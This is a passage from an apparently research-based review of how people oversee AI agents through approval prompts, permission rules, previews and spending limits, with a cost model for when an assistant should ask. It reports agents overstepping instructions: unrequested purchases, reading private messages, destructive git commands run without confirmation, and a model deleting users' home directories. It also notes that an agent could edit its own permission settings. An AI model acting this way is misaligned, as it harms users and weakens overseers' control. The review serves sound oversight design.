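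Companies could also check whether people are paying attention without planting errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking whether people spend longer on complex requests, disagree less often over time, and ask for more information when the stakes rise. If review times fall while approvals stay constant, people may be paying less attention. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people know they are judged by it.

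In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%) than the rest (43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more.

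*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. A company that sees approvals rise therefore can't assume that its users trust the agent more.

### Accepting mistakes while having the final say

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a confirmation request lets a traveller approve a hotel with one click but replacing it takes five minutes, the traveller has less control in practice than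 the choice between the two options implies.

People don't always follow a machine's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, the experiment on identifying aircraft, both groups switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in at most 9% of cases. But participants had to identify each aircraft themselves before they saw the advice. A traveller who receives a finished draft usually hasn't chosen a flight to compare it with, which may make a bad choice easier to accept.

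*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to the travel assistant. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Seven of the 18 actions the agent attempted went beyond its instructions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

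One group had to approve or deny every action. In another, a language model let eight routine actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that the user had not requested. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
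|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every time | 18 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model passes doubtful actions to the user | 10 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 on average | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Selection explains some of that approval rate, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see the request. But the last column includes what the "never" rules blocked, and this group still blocked the least.

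After correction for multiple tests, the rule-writing group's difference from the group that decided every time was statistically significant, but its difference from the group with the model was not. Yan also added some people to the rule-writing group later without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Participants reported feeling a high degree of control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between the rule-writers and the others. So people can feel equally in control of an agent whether they stop 60% or 40% of its unrequested actions.

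Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. In the group that decided every time, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, perhaps because it seemed helpful. Approving access to bank transactions or private messages looks more like a mistake, although the accounts were imaginary, so no one risked exposing real information.

### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems will get worse as agents improve. Agents can make serious mistakes that people won't find by checking the final result, so someone has to supervise them while they work. This takes attention, judgment and knowledge of the task. But supervising agents tires people, and people who leave the work to agents lose the practice that keeps their knowledge fresh. In the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and colleagues say current designs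 make this worse by interrupting people constantly, showing them too much information too quickly, and leaving them to cope with it.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moments when it fails. She called this an "irony of automation".

Mitchell and colleagues add a newer concern about training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's quick "yes" counts as much as a careful one. Training on such data could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken people's judgment further. The worry is reasonable, but Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop and do not show that it has happened.

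The claim about attention has the most support. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. People may also be dividing their attention. Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of a group of less engaged users. Reading requests from several agents at once is hard, though Cursor's figures don't show that these users review anything badly.

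The evidence that people lose skill is more limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, as well as developers' own accounts of losing focus. Neither measures whether people become worse at catching an agent's mistakes.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They skimmed its output, assumed that it had followed its plan, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it.

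The interviewees also tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before. That developer was supervising work they had never had the skill to do, not losing a skill. Most of the interviewees, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in mid-2025, so habits may have changed since.

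Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which is some evidence against the argument. If using agents simply made people passive, they should interrupt less as they gain experience. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that people can notice when an agent has misunderstood the task and still overlook a rare dangerous command. Researchers could settle the question by planting errors for the same people over several months and comparing those who use agents for everything with those who still do part of the work by hand.

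### Asking less and showing more

One reply is that the problem is bad requests, which companies can fix by asking less often and showing people more useful information. Asking less often clearly saves effort, and with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often. Automatic review may also be safer than review by an inattentive person, as it was in Anthropic's experiment. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

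It is less clear that people review more carefully when an agent asks less often. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every unrequested action to people and spared them eight routine requests, yet they approved slightly more of the unrequested actions than people who had to decide every time. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no clear gain in how many people noticed privacy leaks. Both experiments were short, and Yan's took about 11 minutes. Fewer requests might help more over a whole working day, as people get tired.

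The case for better information looks stronger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Problems with user review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make the action's effect clear. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often people approve such requests safely.

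According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), people learn the most from plans and from diffs, which show exactly what will change in a file. But most permission requests in commercial products contain only the raw command. A travel assistant could make the same mistake by asking permission to "run payment" instead of saying that it is about to spend 312 euros on a nonrefundable ticket.

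Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. But this may only be because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs. An experiment could settle this by giving half the participants a preview of each action's effects and planting the same errors for everyone.

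Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this reply. Their own proposals include grouping related actions so that people can review them together, and asking people only about decisions that need human judgment. But they argue that interface design can't make up for a long shift or a lack of expertise, so employers also have to provide breaks, rotate the work and let people practise without AI.

### Blame without control

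Someone who approves an action may have to answer for it even if they had little chance to prevent the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, she wrote, the person in a complex automated system may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails. The Straits Times article *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* applies this idea to AI systems that work too fast for people to check, and suggests that blaming the person may be unfair and prevent the right repairs.

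Suppose a company requires an employee to approve 60 trips a day that an assistant has booked for colleagues. The assistant shows the price and dates, but the refund rules are two screens away. If an expensive ticket turns out to be non-refundable, the records will show that the employee approved it. The company can blame the employee and leave the screen unchanged, so the next reviewer will probably make the same mistake.

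To have real control, an employee needs the relevant facts, enough time to read them, enough knowledge to judge them, and the freedom to say no. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that nobody will stop a system if they expect to be penalized for it. An employee whose manager counts approvals per hour is in that position, even if the "reject" button works.

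Blame can also affect trust, because colleagues who fault the approver may go on thinking well of the assistant.

### Trust that the system has not earned

Control can make people trust a system too much when they overestimate how many of its mistakes they will catch. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in one of every 100 bookings. A traveller who expects to catch nine in ten of these mistakes will expect one bad trip in 1,000. If the traveller catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the actual rate is nearly nine in 1,000. Letting the assistant book important trips might be sensible at the first rate but not at the second.

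Serious mistakes are rare, so a traveller may approve hundreds of the assistant's requests without trouble, whether or not they read them. This good experience reflects how seldom the assistant fails, but the traveller may take it as proof that their checks work.

A safeguard that appears in the interface but isn't active is riskier than a social media slider that does nothing, because people may rely on the safeguard to protect their files. In *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*, another discussion on Cursor's forum, a reply confirms that one mode ignored the user's list of commands that could run without approval, and calls the interface misleading. Users could reasonably believe that the agent would ask before running any command not on the list.

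False confidence in one's own checks may lead to unearned trust, but this is still an inference, because Yan measured how much control people felt but not how much they trusted the agent, and Anthropic reports no trust ratings from its testers. A study could ask people how many of ten planted mistakes they expect to catch, count how many they catch, and then tell them their score. If people who overestimated themselves then become less willing to give the assistant another task, they had been relying on their own checks more than on the assistant.

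## What practitioners recommend

Advice on user control comes from technology companies, academic researchers, consumer magazines and, in Europe, the law. Most of it is about what should happen before, while or after an assistant acts. Much of it isn't meant to raise trust. Dubiel and colleagues want assistants to lower people's trust when it is too high, and companies often present approval steps as protection against mistakes. A recommendation can therefore be worth following even if it has no effect on trust.

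*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft, contains 18 guidelines, several of them about control. Users should be able to call up a system easily, dismiss it, correct it when it is wrong, and set what it monitors and how it behaves. The researchers had 49 design practitioners check the guidelines against 20 popular products. The test showed that designers can understand and apply the guidelines, but it did not show whether people trust the resulting products more.

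Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, also from 2019, advises designers to leave people in charge of tasks they enjoy, tasks they are personally responsible for, high-stakes tasks, and tasks where their preferences are hard to put into words. The advice about enjoyment has some support, since people in the delegation survey described earlier wanted less automation when they expected it to make a task less fulfilling.

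### Before the assistant acts

Many guides recommend letting people set limits in advance. Dubiel and colleagues suggest that an assistant should learn a user's preferences before their first real task and explain its default choices, such as priority shipping, so that the user can change them. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* recommends giving users settings that apply to everything the system does.

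*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which draws on posts by people who use the agent OpenClaw, points out that such settings can't stop an agent from spending money once it is running. It recommends a ceiling that the agent cannot exceed, rather than an alert that the user has to watch for. If a traveller set a limit of 400 euros, the agent could not spend more than that, even while the traveller was asleep. The paper also recommends that agents start with narrow access to a person's files and accounts. When the user grants more access, the agent should show exactly what it will be able to reach.

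The evidence for restricting access is fairly good. In the privacy experiment by Zhang and colleagues, keeping secrets from an agent raised trust more than any change in when it asked for approval, although some of that trust may have come from the agent's better behaviour. Spending ceilings make sense because they work even when the user isn't paying attention, but the experiments described earlier didn't test whether they raise trust.

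Rules set in advance are less useful if they only postpone the decision, as most did in Yan's experiment. Yan concludes that people may be unwilling or unable to turn a preference for deciding case by case into a broad rule. Yan recommends showing people which decisions each rule settles now and which it leaves for later. For example, next to "Ask me about hotel upgrades", a travel assistant could display, "You will still have to catch any upgrade you don't want."

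*Assistant or Actor?* recommends separate permissions for different kinds of action, like those on a phone. A user might tell the agent always to ask before sending an email, never to ask before searching files, and to ask once about writing files and remember the answer. This fits the students' ratings, since they wanted approval far more for the email than for any other task. However, the paper warns that people who face too many settings may allow or block everything.

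Belosevic wants designers to replace on/off controls with graded ones, such as an adjustable level of initiative. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an example with three levels, on a platform where AI agents help researchers run scientific computing jobs. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it edits files in the user's project freely but asks before writing anywhere else or submitting a job. At "autopilot", it never asks.

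After trying out the system, the builders realized that an agent that can edit any file could edit its own permission settings, so they added the rule about writing elsewhere. This is a good security reason for the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule makes researchers trust the agent more. The test-score experiments suggest that having some control matters more to people than how much they have, so going from two levels to five might not increase trust much. The extra levels could still spare people unnecessary requests.

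People also need to be able to set a limit without giving permission. *Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and that limits stay in place when the agent changes its plan. Tom's Guide gives consumers similar advice about dots, which are assistants in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. Its article *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests telling a dot that a $100 budget for a coffee maker is not permission to buy one.

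The same article notes that telling a dot to protect private information doesn't restrict its access to that information. To restrict it, the user has to disconnect the relevant app, and even then the dot may keep what it has already learned. All seven of the article's rules are written instructions of this kind. They are worth giving, but they may make users feel more in control than they are.

### While the assistant works

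*Assistant or Actor?* recommends that an agent show a preview and ask for confirmation before any action that other people will see or that the user can't undo. When asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. So there is good evidence that people want previews, but much less evidence that previews raise trust. In the business-trip experiment, an approval step that also listed the trip's details had no clear effect on trust.

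Previews don't reliably prevent mistakes either. Most people who received a subtly wrong cancellation letter in Yang's experiment sent it anyway. A preview should therefore point out what matters most, for example by putting "This letter suspends your investment and does not cancel it" above the text. *Assistant or Actor?* adds that previews slow the agent down, and that in a long task it may be impossible to preview a later step before the earlier ones are complete.

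Dubiel and colleagues suggest helping people examine results as well as approve them. In one of their sample dialogues, a user asks by voice for a cheap flight to Helsinki, and the assistant plots the available flights on a smartwatch by price and travel time. When the user asks whether there are cheaper options, the assistant hesitates audibly before saying that it can't search every provider. This answer seems useful because the user learns what the list leaves out, which a confirmation request might not reveal. But the dialogues are illustrations that the researchers did not test on users.

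Microsoft's guidelines recommend making a system's mistakes easy to correct. Whether the evidence supports this depends on the company's goal. Being able to adjust forecasts made people much more willing to use a model, but people who had to correct an image-recognition system's mistakes trusted it less. In the experiment by He and colleagues, editing the assistant's plans helped with some tasks and did harm in others. It probably makes most sense to invite corrections on matters the user knows more about than the assistant, such as whether they mind a long walk to the office.

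Companies also have to decide how often the assistant should speak without being asked. *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2024) proposes three qualities for assistants that take the initiative. Intelligence means anticipating what the task will need. Adaptivity is about timing and includes patience and awareness of the assistant's own limits. Civility means respecting people's boundaries, such as privacy. An assistant that keeps asking clarifying questions is civil but not adaptive, a type Deng and colleagues nickname "Doggie". They cite a user study that found systems should ask such questions only when necessary.

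Dubiel and colleagues describe a study that supports this concern about initiative, in which Andolina and colleagues built a search agent that listened to people's conversations and looked up related information without being asked. The agent improved the experience of searching together, partly because people could maintain eye contact, but they felt less in control and trusted the agent less. However, Cai and colleagues found no general effect on trust when their music chatbot made suggestions. One difference is that its users could ask for suggestions by pressing a button, or skip them. The three qualities are a sensible checklist, but the evidence doesn't show how much each affects trust.

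An assistant can also interrupt to make people reconsider. In another dialogue by Dubiel and colleagues, a user orders their usual burger, and the assistant points out that this is their fourth fast-food order of the week and asks why they want it. The researchers cite evidence that asking for reasons could reduce compulsive online shopping, but it comes from people shopping without an assistant. They also admit that users may find the question confrontational. The question could make an assistant seem caring or nosy, so a company should test it before assuming it will increase trust.

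Most guides recommend letting people pause or stop an assistant. This is good advice regardless of how it affects trust, but the button has to work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways interactions with agents fail, distinguishes having too little control from failed interventions, in which someone notices a problem and tries to stop the agent but doesn't regain control. ChatGPT users could easily run into the second problem. Tom's Guide reports that people can pause a dot from its profile, but may have to separately stop scheduled tasks and any work the dot has passed to other OpenAI products. A user who pauses a dot could reasonably assume that everything has stopped.

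### After it has finished

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about being able to undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. Undo is attractive because it takes no effort when all goes well. The students' comments about the email that couldn't be recalled suggest that it also affects how people feel about an agent acting alone. But the experiments described earlier didn't compare otherwise identical assistants with and without an undo button, so its effect on trust is unknown.

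An undo button can't reverse a permanent action, and software can't always tell in advance which actions are permanent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI's model mistakenly wiped some users' entire home directories while trying to change a temporary setting. The handful of cases all occurred in a mode that gave the model full access with no sandbox. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and steering users towards safer modes. Backups would have protected these users better than a request to confirm what looked like a routine step.

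*Assistant or Actor?* recommends a running log of the files an agent reads, creates or changes. This would have helped the students who were surprised to find a new file in their folder, and they wouldn't have had to approve anything. The researchers warn that people will ignore a log with too much detail. A log could also lower trust by revealing mistakes that people would otherwise have missed. If the company's goal is appropriate trust rather than more trust, the log should have this effect.

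In a survey, Belosevic objects more broadly to such advice because many tools leave users to find errors, interpret confidence scores and judge what is too private to share, while the company does little to fix the underlying weaknesses. The tools also tend to be designed for people who know a lot about AI, and it is often unclear whether users benefit from them or ignore them. Belosevic therefore recommends studying control over long periods in everyday use. Until researchers do that, it makes sense to prefer measures that need little attention from users, such as spending ceilings, backups and restricted access.

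### What companies tell their assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 version already recommended controlling side effects to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026. In this version, OpenAI expects models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend.

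Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new version in which the model is asked to book a business trip to London. Before booking, the model should propose precise limits to the user, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must then stay within them, even if it thinks exceeding them would benefit the user. A person who approves limits like these makes one decision instead of a dozen, and that decision is probably easier than judging each fare.

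In another example, a user has allowed the model to pay a supplier's regular bills of up to $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the model should still stop, because fraudsters often supply false details to divert payments. This form of risk-contingent autonomy depends on the model recognizing the warning sign.

A vague instruction doesn't give the model unlimited freedom. If a user tells it to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee waived, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, the model must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it has failed and ask whether the user wants to pay.

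The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers users who try to restrain themselves. If a user has told ChatGPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and then asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check whether they want to make an exception, and place the order if they do. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, on the blog thezvi, that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, or at least make exceptions much harder to get. Yan's results support the practical side of this argument, because a rule that users can override with a quick "yes" does little to restrain them. But a stricter rule would require the assistant to refuse a clear request from its user, so the choice depends on whether the user's earlier instruction or later request should take priority.

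OpenAI also made its rule on controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this, but reports an assessment by the AI model Opus that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change increases user control in one sense, since people can waive the protection, but someone who waives it without understanding the consequences may end up with less control over what happens.

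Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Users therefore can't rely on the document to ensure that ChatGPT will ask before acting. Controls outside the model are harder to bypass. According to Tom's Guide, purchases through ChatGPT Wallet require the user's approval and a biometric check. Dots can also make approved purchases with the user's saved payment details on a shop's website, so the article recommends giving the dot one rule for every payment method.

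Other companies make different choices. Anthropic has made automatic review the default for Claude Code on several of its plans. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft reflects the company's intentions more than its current assistants' behavior.

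### The standard and the law

ISO/IEC TS 8200 is a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, for organizations that develop or use them. It covers how people can observe a system's state, how control passes between the system and a person, and how to test that this works. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only books trips would not normally be high-risk. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues write that overseers must be able to, among other things, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, and intervene in or override the system.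 Under a separate article, organizations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

As first passed, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively, so companies should check which dates are in force.

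The law is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, so research on trust has little bearing on whether the law is right. Mitchell and colleagues object, more relevantly, that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people can realistically do it.

### When should an assistant ask?

Much of the advice depends on choosing which actions justify interrupting the user. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for builders, recommends always asking before irreversible actions, such as sending emails or making purchases. It also recommends more caution when an action affects other people, is expensive or is new to the agent, and when the agent is unsure what the user wants. The list is helpful but doesn't cover what to do when its items conflict. A two-word reply such as "Thanks, Ana" is irreversible and reaches another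 person, yet few people would want to be asked to approve it.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposes that an assistant choose what to do by comparing the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option, given how likely it is that the person wants help. The paper describes LookOut, an assistant for scheduling and managing meetings. According to Mutlu's course slides on the paper, LookOut decided when to help people schedule meetings from their email. Such an assistant can't be sure that someone reading an email wants to schedule a meeting. If it opens the calendar uninvited, it may interrupt the person unnecessarily, and if it does nothing, they may have to do the work by hand. It could also ask, which has its own benefits and drawbacks.

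A simplified version of this idea gives a rule for confirmation requests. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant is about to make a mistake, *d* the chance that the user catches the mistake if asked, *H* the harm if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of asking. If the assistant acts alone, the expected cost is *pH*. If it asks, the user misses a share 1 − *d* of the mistakes, and the request itself costs *c*:

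cost of acting alone = *pH*

cost of asking = *p*(1 − *d*)*H* + *c*

Asking is cheaper when:

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose an assistant is about to send an email to a client. The email has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, which would do 60 euros' worth of harm. Reading a request for approval takes the user about a minute, which is worth 50 cents. If the user catches 80% of mistakes, asking prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.40 euros of harm. That is more than 50 cents, so the assistant should ask.

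Now suppose the assistant is about to rename a file. The chance of a mistake is the same, but fixing a bad name takes only one euro's worth of time. Asking prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.04 euros of harm, so the assistant should rename the file without asking.

The table shows the expected cost of each choice as the user becomes less attentive. The last row uses 13.6%, the share of Anthropic's paid testers who refused a dangerous command. All the other numbers are invented.

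| Chance that the user catches a mistake | Email: ask | Email: act alone | Rename: ask | Rename: act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €1.10 | €3.00 | €0.51 | €0.05 |
| 40% | €2.30 | €3.00 | €0.53 | €0.05 |
| 13.6% | €3.09 | €3.00 | €0.54 | €0.05 |

Asking about the file is never worthwhile. Asking about the email is worthwhile only if the user catches more than about 17% of mistakes. Below that, the rule is to send the email without asking. The email is no safer than before, but the burden of the request outweighs the harm it prevents, and the request may also lead the user to believe that someone is checking.

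When *d* is low, it is usually sensible to find another safeguard. *CASEL* (2026), a proposed method for controlling agents, chooses among six options, including having the system verify an action, trying it in a sandbox and not acting at all. A system could also hold each email for ten minutes before sending it. If users spotted half of the mistakes in that time, the expected cost would fall from 3.00 to 1.50 euros without the system having to ask them. That is better than asking a user who catches 40% of mistakes, but worse than asking one who catches 80%.

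We can understand much of the other advice in the same terms. A clear preview raises *d*, and it can also lower *c* if it makes the decision quicker. A spending ceiling or an undo button lowers *H*, and a better model lowers *p*.

The simple rule leaves out how one request affects the next. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which proposes a system for deciding whether an agent should act, ask or refuse, cites older research warning that many confirmation prompts lead to automation bias and alarm fatigue. If asking about 20 file names made the user half as likely to catch a mistake in the next email, reducing *d* from 80% to 40%, the email's expected cost would rise by 1.20 euros. The file name requests would then be even more wasteful than the table suggests. However, people in Yan's short experiment did not review more carefully when they had fewer requests, so it is uncertain how much attention users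 would regain if the system asked less often.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates what share of an agent's actions people should review. Its formula counts only the cost of review for a reviewed action, which assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. Under that assumption, if the harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best share is about a fifth. Once the harm exceeds the cost, people should review everything. But if reviewers caught only one mistake in seven, reviewing everything could cost a lot and still let most of the harm through.

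Asking a person can introduce mistakes. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) describes a robot that can repair a fault itself or ask a person first. In its example, the person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If asking carries a penalty of 3 units, the robot should ask when its own diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. That threshold falls to 24% at 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

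*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) distinguishes three drawbacks of asking the user: the interruption, the time it takes to answer, and the delay. If an agent asks a traveller to approve a fare at three in the morning, answering may take only a few seconds, but the request either wakes the traveller or waits until morning, when the fare may be gone.

All these calculations require an estimate of *p*, which usually has to come from the system that may be wrong. If the assistant put the chance of a mistake in the client email at 0.5% instead of 5%, the expected harm prevented by asking would come to only 24 cents, and the assistant would send the email without asking. A company can reduce this problem by measuring how often the assistant makes mistakes with each kind of action and using that rate instead of the assistant's own estimate.

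The rule also treats a confirmation request only as a way to catch mistakes. The students who objected to the unapproved email wanted the final say even when they thought the agent had done a good job. A company could account for this by counting the value people place on deciding for themselves as a benefit of asking. That value is probably higher for a message to a professor than for a file name, and may be close to zero for a traveller who has asked the assistant to stop bothering them.
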